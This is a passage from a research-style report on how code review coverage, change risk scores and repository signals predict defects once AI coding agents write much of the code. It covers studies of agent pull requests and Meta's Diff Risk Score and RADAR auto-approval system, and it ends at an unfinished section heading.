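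### Reviews by machines

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) separates human from machine reviewers in AIDev's smaller set. It compares agent and human pull requests in the repositories that had both. The table gives each group as a share of all pull requests, including those never merged.

| | Agent, all repositories | Agent, shared repositories | Human, shared repositories |
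|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 38.6% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Reviewed only by machines | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, 71% of agent pull requests had a review, but machines were the only reviewers for 58% of those. A project with these figures could report coverage of 71% if it counts machine-only reviews, or 30% if it doesn't. Agent code gets slightly more review than human code by the first measure, and almost the same amount by the second.

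Even the 30% includes comments that don't evaluate code. About 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request for Copilot to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. The remaining comments include many like "thanks" and "looks good to me", which Duma and colleagues couldn't reliably separate from technical feedback.

The 30% could also be too low, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer had read every line before approving it.

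Kraishan studied the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Duma and colleagues and found review records for 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's, with the other agents in between. Even if every agent except Codex had matched Copilot, overall coverage would be 21.5%, well below Duma and colleagues' 38.6%. The two studies must have counted different things as reviews, so coverage figures from different papers are hard to compare even when the data are the same.

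### How coverage changed inside one company

Silent approvals are common in at least one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the period | Late in the period |
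|---|---|---|
| A human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

If review coverage counted reviews by both agents and humans, it would not show the decline in human review, and even a count of only human reviews would understate the decline in written feedback. A measure that excluded approvals without comments, like the one Duma and colleagues used, would omit the human reviewer on about half of the company's pull requests.

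The shares also don't show the growth in volume. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025. For every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, about 390 had a written human comment and 110 had no human review. Of the corresponding 3,100 in April 2026, about 650 had a comment and 990 had no human review. People commented on more pull requests, but the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

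AI-authored pull requests at the company were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests when He and colleagues compared work by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Human review coverage had fallen for both, partly because the company had begun to let automated reviewers approve some changes.

### Whether coverage still carries information

The best evidence that coverage still tells us something about agent code comes from Xia and Miller. For 177 of their projects, they estimated a hazard ratio for how soon developers changed agent lines relative to human lines, which they call the agentic maintenance burden. They then tested whether six characteristics of a project predicted it:

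- the share of merged pull requests with no review
- technical debt, a score for problems that make code harder to maintain
- the number of human contributors
- the share of changed files that were tests
- the share of the agents' changes that were in source code
- the agents' share of all changed lines

Only the no-review rate was significant on its own. Moving from a project that reviews everything to one that reviews nothing multiplies the expected hazard ratio by 1.75 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.04). For a rise of 10 percentage points, this works out as:

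1.75^0.1 = 1.058, or about 6% more burden

The same calculation gives an interval from 0.1% to 12%. Because the model multiplies the hazard ratio at each step, the effect compounds over larger differences. For a project that leaves 60% of its pull requests unreviewed, compared with one that leaves 20%, there are four steps of 10 points:

1.06^4 = 1.26, or about 26% more burden

If developers changed agent and human lines at the same rate in the project that leaves 20% unreviewed, we would expect them to change agent lines at a rate about 26% higher than human lines in the project that leaves 60% unreviewed. The interval runs from almost no difference to 56% higher.

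The evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. The interval only just excludes no effect, and Xia and Miller chose the six characteristics after screening a larger set, which makes a borderline result more likely to arise by chance. Together, the six explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

The measurements also don't fit the question very closely. The burden includes every kind of modification, from bug fixes to new features. The no-review rate covers both human and agent pull requests, and its definition doesn't distinguish human reviews from machine reviews.

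Xia and Miller interpret the results as a sign that weak safeguards make agent code more burdensome. But projects where tests made up more of the changed files tended to have a higher burden, although this wasn't statistically significant (multiplier 1.90, interval 0.85 to 4.26).

### Why the association may not be causal

Comparing lines within a project controls for the project's overall pace of change, but not for differences in what people and agents work on. Teams that skip review may also tend to give agents the experimental features while people maintain the stable core. Agent-written lines would then change sooner in those projects even if review had no effect.

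Xia and Miller measured the burden and the no-review rate over the same year, so the burden could also raise the no-review rate. For example, a team might review a large agent feature, merge it, and then correct it with five small pull requests that nobody reviews. Those corrections would increase the burden and leave five of the six pull requests without review.

A manager also can't use a pattern between projects to decide which changes to review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within projects, agent pull requests with more review items were more likely to need a fix, probably because reviewers write more about changes that worry them. A project could benefit from more review even if its most discussed changes remain its riskiest.

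Comparing agents makes coverage look even less useful. In Kraishan's data, Copilot had the highest coverage and about twice the revert rate of Codex, which had the lowest coverage. People used the two agents in different repositories and probably for different tasks, so this doesn't mean that review causes reverts.

The study by He and colleagues is a better test because it follows one company over time. The share of pull requests with human review fell by 21 percentage points, but the share that were reverts also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored work. Automated review expanded over the same period and may have caught some of the mistakes that people would have found. But He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and miss many defects and incidents, so the results are mainly evidence against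 a sudden collapse in quality.

Review coverage probably reflects something about how a project handles agent code, but researchers haven't shown that it predicts bugs in that code. To test this directly, they would record who reviewed each agent change and whether it later needed a verified bug fix, comparing only changes of similar size and purpose in the same project. To find out how many bugs reviews prevent, a team would also have to assign some reviews at random.

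### What happens when only machines review

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes for agent pull requests in AIDev whose reviewers had left comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only machines had reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. They closed 34.9% of the first group and 21.6% of the second without merging, and the rest were still open.

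Merge rates are poor evidence for Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that review agents shouldn't replace human reviewers, though the conclusion may be good advice. Merging shows that a project accepted a change, not that the change worked. A reviewer that found serious bugs would lower the merge rate even though it was reviewing well. Some of these changes may also have been closed because no maintainer wanted them, with nobody commenting before the project eventually closed them. In those cases, the bot's review would not have affected the outcome.

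The researchers also examined the comments on the 98 machine-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it raised a problem such as a crash, a security weakness or poor performance, and they identified these problems mainly by keywords. At most 30% of the comments were useful by this definition in 59 of the pull requests, while at least 80% were in 18.

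This measure can easily miss good advice. A comment saying "this should be >=" would have prevented the free-shipping bug, but it contains none of the obvious keywords. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't score the comments on merged pull requests or those by human reviewers, so we can't tell whether noisy comments led to rejection or whether people's comments would have scored better. GitHub's security scanner was the most common reviewer, with 36 of the 98 pull requests, and it looks for specific weaknesses rather than reviewing a change as a colleague would.

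A study they cite compares review agents with human reviewers, which theirs does not. It found that developers addressed 60% of human review comments but only between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from review agents. Developers may ignore a correct comment, but a gap this large suggests that many of the automated comments weren't worth acting on. AIDev ends in mid-2025, so these results are for older tools, and current review agents may do much better.

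Better review tools could still miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that review agents often check code written by an agent from the same provider. If both agents make the same error about how a library works, the reviewer will approve the faulty code, however thorough its review. Combining tools from different companies might help, but models trained on similar material could still share some errors.

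Xia and Miller separate human and machine review for a different reason. They argue that human review limits the pace of new code to roughly what people can keep up with. Automated review removes that limit, and a team that comes to depend on the faster pace will find it hard to slow down again. This implies that coverage by even an excellent review bot can't fully substitute for human coverage, because a bot's reviews don't show that anybody on the team has seen the code. Xia and Miller don't claim that machines review less well, and they have no data on the question.

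### Reviews are getting thinner without visible agents too

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, tested whether adopting agents causes shorter reviews. The study followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity.

After agents arrived, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the comparison group. Suppose the average review fell from 3.0 comments to 2.2 where agents were active and from 3.0 to 2.3 in the comparison group. Agents would then explain only 0.1 of the 0.8 drop. Awan concludes that the decline reflects a wider trend rather than the adoption of agents. The clearest change that seemed to come from agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer.

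However, some developers in the comparison group may have used agents that left no trace, or asked a model to summarise a change before approving it. If the same happened in both groups, AI could have contributed to the general trend without appearing in the difference between them. Awan's result rules out the simplest explanation, that reviews become thinner only where developers visibly use agents, but it doesn't rule out a broader effect of AI on how people review.

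This also makes coverage harder to compare over time. If a typical review involves less reading than it did two years ago, a project whose coverage has stayed at 90% is checking its code less thoroughly. A prediction model trained on older data would treat 90% coverage then and now as equivalent.

### Which coverage a team should record

The most useful single figure is the share of merged pull requests that were approved or commented on by a person who neither wrote the change nor prompted the agent. Machine reviews and comments that only instruct an agent don't count. By this measure, the student discount that Ana merged had no independent review.

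But a single figure discards information that might turn out to matter, so a team should put each merged pull request into one of four groups:

- **Independent review.** Someone other than the author or prompter reviewed it.
- **Author-only review.** The author or prompter was the only person who reviewed it.
- **Machine-only review.** An automated reviewer checked it, but no person did.
- **No recorded review.** Nobody left any trace of a review.

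Automated reviewers often check changes that people also review, so the team should record separately whether an automated reviewer took part. Agent and human changes need separate totals, because a team that reviews all its human code and none of its agent code could otherwise report respectable coverage.

For independent reviews, the record should show whether the reviewer commented on the code or only approved it. A rising share of silent approvals on large changes would be a reason to look more closely, though silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, particularly for a two-line change. The record should also show whether the approval came after the last commit. If Chi approves a pull request and the agent then rewrites half of it, her review doesn't cover the rewritten half.

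Most of this information is already on GitHub, except for who prompted the agent. When an agent opens a pull request from its own account, the person who requested the work can look like an independent reviewer. The team would have to record that person's name when the agent starts the task.

He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer. The second seems safer, because a developer with 30 pull requests waiting can meet a coverage target by approving them all unread, and a comment target by writing "nice work" on each. If the team agrees that changes to payments always need an independent reviewer and that corrections to documentation don't, it can check afterwards whether the exempt changes caused less trouble.

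## Experiments and studies of AI adoption in teams

Most mining studies compare agent code with human code after the fact, so differences in who uses agents, and for what, can look like effects of the agents. Researchers can reduce this problem by following teams before and after they adopt AI, or by giving a model the same task on many pieces of code.

With either design, measuring how much a signal changes when a team adopts AI doesn't show whether it still predicts failure afterwards. Suppose that 30% of the files in the higher-churn half of a project have a bug, compared with 10% in the other half. If churn doubles in every file after the team starts using agents, but files in the higher-churn half are still three times as likely to have a bug, churn predicts bugs as well as before. A team that flags every file above a fixed level of churn will get too many warnings, while a team that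 always checks the top half won't be affected. If churn instead stays the same but 20% of the files in each half have a bug, churn no longer helps predict which files have bugs.

### Cursor in 806 open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file, used the same programming languages and had been similarly active in the preceding months.

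The design, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters, much as Awan's study of code reviews did. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without adoption. Their trends matched before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

Adopters added several times as much code in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a static-analysis program, rose by 30% and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. The amount of duplicated code did not change significantly, although GitClear has found that duplication is increasing.

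The extra warnings seem to come mainly from the extra code. In a second model, which also adjusted for each project's warnings in the previous month, warnings rose almost in proportion to the size of the codebase, and Cursor had no detectable effect beyond that. Complexity was still 9% higher with Cursor. The two models' results for warnings differ, which is a little odd because the first model also adjusted for lines of code. If the second model is right, Cursor projects have no more warnings than other projects of the same size.

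A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, so the averages probably understate the effect of heavy use. The increases were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits. On the other hand, 382 of the adopters may also have used other AI tools, such as Copilot.

He et al. found that when warnings or complexity rose, projects added less code the following month. This result concerns development speed rather than failures, and it pools projects with and without Cursor, so it can't show whether the relationship changed after adoption. The study also didn't measure ownership or review coverage, though these would mean little in many of the projects because the median project had three contributors.

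### Review after agents arrive at a firm

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied AI adoption at companies using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data combine GitHub activity with records from Jira, where teams list their tasks and mark them as resolved. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal and security approval took longer at some than at others, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it.

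The August version of the paper covers 718 firms. Woodruff's newsletter article *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes a 14 November update with fewer firms but five more months of data. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes the August results on review. The table shows the changes after firms adopted agents.

| | August version (718 firms, data to March 2026) | November version (655 firms, data to August 2026) |
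|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +14%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

News coverage of this study mostly concerned the August finding that firms wrote far more code without completing significantly more work. The November update weakens that finding. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase in completed work of more than 12%, but their November estimate is slightly above 12%. Newer agents may have contributed to the increase, since the update added data from April to August 2026. Completed work still grew much less than code did. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but releases by only about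 30%.

In the August version, the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, rising by 12 percentage points from 13%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary. These firms had more changes to score, but the average size of a pull request didn't change significantly. That matters for just-in-time prediction, which relies heavily on the size of a change.

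Pipeline Mag interprets the increase in requested changes as a sign that agents are submitting worse drafts, but the firms may also have become stricter. Chen and Stratton interviewed an engineer who said their company had begun to require senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. Both explanations could be true, and firm-wide totals can't separate them.

The two explanations differ in how reliably a requested change indicates a faulty draft. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 drafts used to contain a serious fault, and that reviewers sent back 130 of them and missed 20. If agents raise the number of faulty drafts to 270 and reviewers send back 250, the share sent back rises from 13% to 25%, but reviewers still miss 20. If the number of faulty drafts instead stays at 150 and reviewers send back 120 extra drafts with no serious fault, the share rises by the same amount and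 reviewers again miss 20. Nearly every request for changes identifies a faulty draft in the first case, but only slightly more than half do in the second.

The bug reports are consistent with either explanation. Woodruff says that the November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Since developers were opening more pull requests, this is some evidence that the average merged change did not become more likely to cause a reported bug. But Jira doesn't record every failure, and a developer who passes a bug straight to an agent may never log it. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be more careful than most.

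The study therefore shows that review signals change when firms adopt agents. It doesn't appear to test whether pull requests with more comments or requested changes were more likely to cause bugs later. With data on this scale, researchers could estimate that relationship separately for the months before and after each firm adopted agents.

In the November data, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, so most reviews came from someone with a chance of spotting a mistake. About 80% of firms had some form of AI review by March 2026, but Slashdot reports that these tools accounted for only 10.8% of pull requests. Machine-only review is therefore probably much less common across firms than at the mid-sized company in the previous section.

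### Defects and unstable releases

In *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, presented at the information-systems conference PACIS, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured defects directly at a large Chinese car manufacturer. The company had adopted a Copilot-like assistant that offered code completion and chat. The researchers applied a difference-in-differences design to the company's development logs. They found that adoption brought no statistically significant fall in defect density, but the defects were more severe.

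Average severity can rise without any increase in the number of severe defects. If a program has 100 defects, 20 of them severe, and the assistant prevents 20 of the minor ones, the severe share rises from 20% to 25%. This could explain the results for code completion, where functions had fewer defects for their size but higher average severity. It can't explain the results for chat, where both density and severity were higher. Developers may have used chat when they were stuck on difficult work, in which case those functions would have had more defects anyway.

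The severity result matters for repository signals because most studies that validated churn and ownership counted bugs without weighting them by severity. If AI removes many small mistakes and leaves the serious ones, a signal could keep predicting the number of bugs in a file while becoming worse at predicting the serious ones, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues measured how defects changed with the use of AI but did not test whether any signal could predict them. Their assistant was also not an agent, so the results may not apply to one that writes and tests a whole change.

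Results from DORA, Google's research programme on how companies build and release software, are less reassuring than the bug reports in Jira. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links greater use of AI to faster delivery but also to more instability, which is roughly how often a release causes a problem that the team has to fix. A year earlier, DORA had linked greater use of AI to slower delivery and more instability.

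These findings come from a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, according to Scientific American. In the wording RedMonk (2025) quotes, DORA estimates what a person who uses more AI "will report", compared with someone similar who uses less. Such a person also tends to report better code quality, which is hard to reconcile with greater instability if bad code causes the instability, though people may judge their own code more generously than their company's releases. Teams with unstable software could also be turning to AI to keep up with repairs.

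Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to the volume of changes, which can overwhelm teams that lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. Volume alone would raise the number of failures but not the failure rate. The rate would rise only if the average release also became riskier, perhaps because people had less time to check each one.

The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites a newer DORA report on the financial return from AI. In that report's model, the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. That would mean a fifth more failures for the same number of changes, but the increase is modelled, not based on a count of incidents at real companies.

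DORA's surveys suggest that failures become more common as people use more AI. The surveys don't show whether a team could have predicted those failures from churn, ownership or review coverage.

### Whether a measure made for human code still predicts breakage

One experiment addresses the second question, though for a different kind of measure. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested CodeHealth, which scores a file from 1 to 10 according to how hard it should be for a person to understand. Features such as deeply nested logic and duplicated code lower the score. CodeHealth is calculated from the code rather than its history, so it is a product metric, not a repository-level signal. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth. The other two authors are at Lund University in Sweden.

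The team took 5,000 Python solutions to programming-competition problems, each 60 to 120 lines long. Half were healthy (a score of at least 9). They asked language models to refactor each file, which means improving the design without changing what the program does. They then reran the competition's tests, which every file had passed beforehand, so any failure meant the model had broken the code.

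Five open models refactored all 5,000 files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent running the same Sonnet model, each refactored 1,000.

| Model | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken | Lower risk in healthy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 54% | 63% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 59% | 25% |
| GLM-4 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| gpt-oss | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19% | 28% | 31% |
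| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% | 17% (not significant) |
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% | 27% (not significant) |

All five open models broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. Claude Code broke only 45 files, 19 healthy and 26 unhealthy, which is too few to establish that the measure stops working for better systems. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 59% lower risk in healthy files to a 31% higher one. The team would have needed about 3,500 files in each group, instead of 500, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the size in the table.

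Claude Code's breakage rate was also low partly because it changed so little. It often just renamed variables and tidied the formatting, and in most of the files that still passed their tests, the CodeHealth score stayed the same. The researchers had disabled its ability to run commands, so it couldn't test its own work as a coding agent normally would.

Even for the open models, CodeHealth only weakly predicts which individual files will break. The team trained simple models to predict breakage from CodeHealth, file length and perplexity, a measure of how poorly the language model predicts the code. These models had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. For Qwen, a reviewer who checked only the unhealthy half of the files would find 59% of the broken ones, compared with 50% for a random half. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three inputs, but the team had selected files of similar length, which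 limited how useful length could be.

The experiment gave every file the same task and a clear test of success, which mining studies can't do. But it didn't set how tidy each file was. Untidy solutions may come from harder problems, whose solutions would be easier to break however neatly they were written. Giving the models a tidy and an untidy version of the same solution would separate the effect of tidiness from that of difficulty.

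A failed test also differs from a production failure. In most companies it would stop the change from being merged, so the dangerous mistakes are the ones the tests miss. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that competition code is far from what most developers write. Competition solutions also have no edit history, so researchers can't calculate churn or ownership for them. To test those signals in the same way, researchers could give an agent comparable tasks in high-churn and low-churn files from real projects, let it run the projects' own tests, and count how often its changes fail a second set of tests it never saw.

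## Risk scores for code changes in production at Meta and Amazon

Outside researchers seldom see production incidents, but large companies keep detailed records of theirs. After a serious incident at Meta, engineers investigate the cause and, if it was a code change, record which one. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes using these records to train Diff Risk Score, a model that estimates how likely a new change is to cause an incident. The labels are better than usual for just-in-time prediction because engineers, rather than the SZZ algorithm, identify the faulty change.

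### Deciding what to ship during a code freeze

Meta first used its risk models for code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when it holds back changes to avoid incidents. A complete freeze also delays thousands of harmless changes, so Meta asked experts to list the riskiest parts of the codebase and froze only those. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on past data and found that it would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of the incidents. A logistic regression that scored files would have caught 56% while holding back the same number of changes, and one that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8%.

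During the winter freeze of 2023, the model held back 16% of changes, though developers could still merge some of these by giving a reason. Developers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, and Meta had 52% fewer incidents. Meta had no comparison group, so other improvements during the year may explain some of the drop in incidents. Meta (2025) reported that during a single event in 2024, its developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on its services.

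### Repository signals and the text of the change

The regression that Meta used in production in 2024 relied mainly on change history and incident records.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Lines added and deleted, relative to file size | Version history |
| Number of files changed; whether the change creates new files | Version history |
| Number of people who had modified the files | Version history |
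| Whether the author created the file; number of changes the author had merged | Version history |
| Earlier incidents in the same file or folder | Incident records, matched to version history |
| Whether the code belongs to a critical service | Meta's classification of its services |
| Complexity and programming language | The code |

Relative churn is on the list, and so is the number of contributors, but ownership and review coverage are not.

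Mockus and colleagues show how much each input contributed to a similar model. The strongest was whether any of the files had been part of an earlier incident, which improved the model's fit by 488 points. Whether the code belonged to Meta's core services added 91 points, and churn added 80. The researchers describe churn as lines changed in one place and as the total length of the modified files in another, so some of its contribution may come from file size. The author's earlier work on the same files added only 4 points, which was not significant.

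Changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. Mockus and colleagues attribute this to engineers' intuition, since engineers ask more people to review changes that worry them, and some of those changes fail anyway. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar pattern in agent pull requests. Meta couldn't deploy a model that appeared to discourage review, so the team replaced inputs such as the number of reviewers with others that predicted about as well. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the current interface, which recommends two reviewers for a high-risk change.

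The 2024 paper also tested language models that read only the change's title, test plan and edited code, not information about the author or the file's history. The best was one that Meta had trained on past changes and then fine-tuned to recognise those that caused incidents. The table shows the share of incidents that this model and the regression would have caught in a test on 181,052 later changes, which caused 305 incidents.

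| Share of changes held back | Regression | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Having a language model read the code helps most in identifying the few most dangerous changes. The regression did almost as well at separating the safer half of changes from the riskier half, which matters for automatic approval because that depends on finding a large group of safe changes. Abreu and colleagues also fed the language model's score into the regression but report no results for the combination.

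By 2026, Diff Risk Score used a larger language model, Llama 3 70B. The interface still lists reasons from the repository, such as earlier incidents in the same folder. But the published test data end in October 2023, before agents wrote much of Meta's code, so they can't show whether the score is as accurate for agents' changes as for people's.

Developers also can't tell from a high score what is wrong with a change, which was one of the problems in Google's trial. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the parts of a change that most influenced the language model. Two highlighted blocks, about a quarter of the average change, included the faulty code in 54% of incidents, but the reported percentages suggest a test set of only about 26 incidents. Of the 55 pieces of feedback from developers, 48 were negative, and some developers complained that the tool highlighted test files and boilerplate.

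### Why most flagged changes are harmless

Suppose that 100,000 changes cause 100 incidents, and that a risk score flags the riskiest 10% and catches 60% of the incidents.

flagged: 60 incidents / 10,000 changes = 0.6%

unflagged: 40 incidents / 90,000 changes = 0.044%

A flagged change is about 14 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, yet 9,940 of the 10,000 flagged changes are harmless. A reviewer would have to read an average of 167 flagged changes to find one that would cause an incident. The 60% is an illustration Meta's engineers have used. With the 42.3% from the 2024 test, the incident rates would be 0.42% for flagged changes and 0.064% for unflagged ones.

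The unflagged group still contains 40 of the 100 incidents because it is so large, even though its incident rate is less than half the overall rate of 0.1%. A company that wanted to stop reviewing changes with low scores would therefore need a stricter cutoff or additional checks, and Meta uses both.

### How RADAR approves changes without human review

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, with agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase. The lines in an average human change roughly doubled, and reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within a day. Meta's response was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves some changes without human review. It works in five steps:

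1. **Classify the change by author and source.** RADAR separates human changes from automated ones. The automated sources are programs that apply a fixed rewriting rule, programs that rewrite code with a language model, and runbooks. A runbook is a prepared prompt that gives Meta's coding agent, RACER, one type of task, such as removing unused code.
2. **Apply fixed exclusions.** Open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting rules and code that requires additional reviews always go to a person. Human authors must also have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation, and the change can't be unfinished or previously rejected.
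3. **Check the risk score.** By default, a human change must be among the 5% with the lowest risk. The limit is 20% for AI sources and 50% for runbooks on an approved list.
4. **Review the code with a language model.** The model sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, and looks for bugs, security weaknesses and other risks. Any sign of risk, or a confidence below 8 out of 10, sends the change to a person.
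5. **Run the final checks and merge.** The change must pass automatic validation. An approved automated change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Human authors can merge immediately, with a review afterwards unless the change meets stricter criteria.

Fixed-rule programs skip the risk score and the language model's review because someone has already reviewed the rule. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that it effectively relies on the language model's review instead. RADAR's results therefore don't show how well the risk score works on its own.

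The limit is stricter for people than for AI. This is probably because each runbook repeats one narrow task, so Meta can judge it by its results, while a person's next change may be nothing like the last one.

### Track records for each source

A runbook qualifies only if its record over the previous 60 days shows no incidents, a low revert rate, a low rate of rejection by human reviewers and a minimum number of merged changes. If two runbooks make identical edits but one has a history of reverts, RADAR will block that one and let the other proceed. Programs that rewrite code with a language model need an approved configuration, but they don't have to pass the 60-day test.

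A runbook's record is probably the closest thing in production to a replacement for author experience, because it covers one type of task. A count of all commits by "the agent" would mix easy and difficult work.

Sixty days without an incident can still be weak evidence. Liu and colleagues put the incident rate at about two in a thousand changes. At that rate, a runbook that was exactly as risky as the average change would have an 82% chance of getting through 100 changes without an incident:

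0.998^100 = 0.82

A bad runbook would have to merge about 1,500 changes before the chance that it had caused no incidents fell to 5%. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes that Meta requires. RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week across all its runbooks, so the busiest could reach 1,500 within 60 days, but many others probably couldn't. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents and would expose a bad runbook sooner.

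Rejections become less informative once a runbook qualifies, however, because fewer people read its changes, and its rejection rate could fall for that reason alone. A new underlying model could also make the record out of date, even if the prompt stayed the same.

### What RADAR's results show

By the May 2026 paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

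These rates use all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. People may have merged some of those later and abandoned others, and an abandoned change can't cause an incident. If none of them was ever merged, the incident rate per merged change would be 1.6 times as high, or about 1/31 of the rate for other changes.

The larger problem is that RADAR chooses safe changes, so selection alone could plausibly account for the whole difference. In Abreu and colleagues' test, the riskier half of changes caused 84.6% to 88.5% of the incidents, depending on the model. The safer half's incident rate was therefore about an eighth to a fifth of the riskier half's before anyone changed how they were reviewed. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favours edits such as formatting and removing unused code, which would widen the gap.

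The comparison could favor RADAR even if RADAR led to more incidents than human review. Suppose people review 100,000 changes, of which 50,000 simple ones cause 10 incidents and 50,000 difficult ones cause 190. RADAR then takes over the simple changes and misses problems that people would have caught, so those changes cause 20 incidents. Their incident rate has doubled to 0.04%, but it is still less than one ninth of the 0.38% rate for the difficult changes.

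Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal. They also had experts examine RADAR's incidents, who apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This conclusion is more relevant than the ratio of one fiftieth, though it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed.

Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The team reports that safety remained stable, but gives only overall rates, without separate figures for before and after. The most useful figure would be the incident rate among changes between the old and new thresholds, since only those became eligible.

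A fair comparison would send a random selection of the changes RADAR was ready to approve to human reviewers, let RADAR approve the rest, and follow both groups for the same length of time. Incidents are too rare to compare quickly. If about 0.2% of other changes cause an incident, RADAR's rate is about 0.004%, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 590,000 changes in each group. Comparing reverts would take fewer changes. If 0.5% of approved changes are normally reverted, about 86,000 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.6%. At its peak volume, RADAR could approve that many in less than two weeks, but people would have to review another 86,000 that it would otherwise have approved.

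Meta has run randomised trials on high-risk changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a trial of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. Meta randomly assigned an extra reviewer to about half of them and warned their authors if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors abandoned 13% more changes in this group, and 9.6% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. The time from publication to merging rose by only 0.45%.

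Because the assignment was random, the extra reviewer and warning probably caused these differences. But the trial didn't measure incidents, and a lower score doesn't prove that the code became safer. At the incident rates in the 2024 test data, each group would have had only about 70 incidents, enough to detect only a large effect.

Other projects are adopting similar systems without waiting for such evidence. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the machine-learning library PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the code-analysis company Sonar describe comparable ways to automate approval while people check the riskier changes.

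### Amazon's Prime Video study

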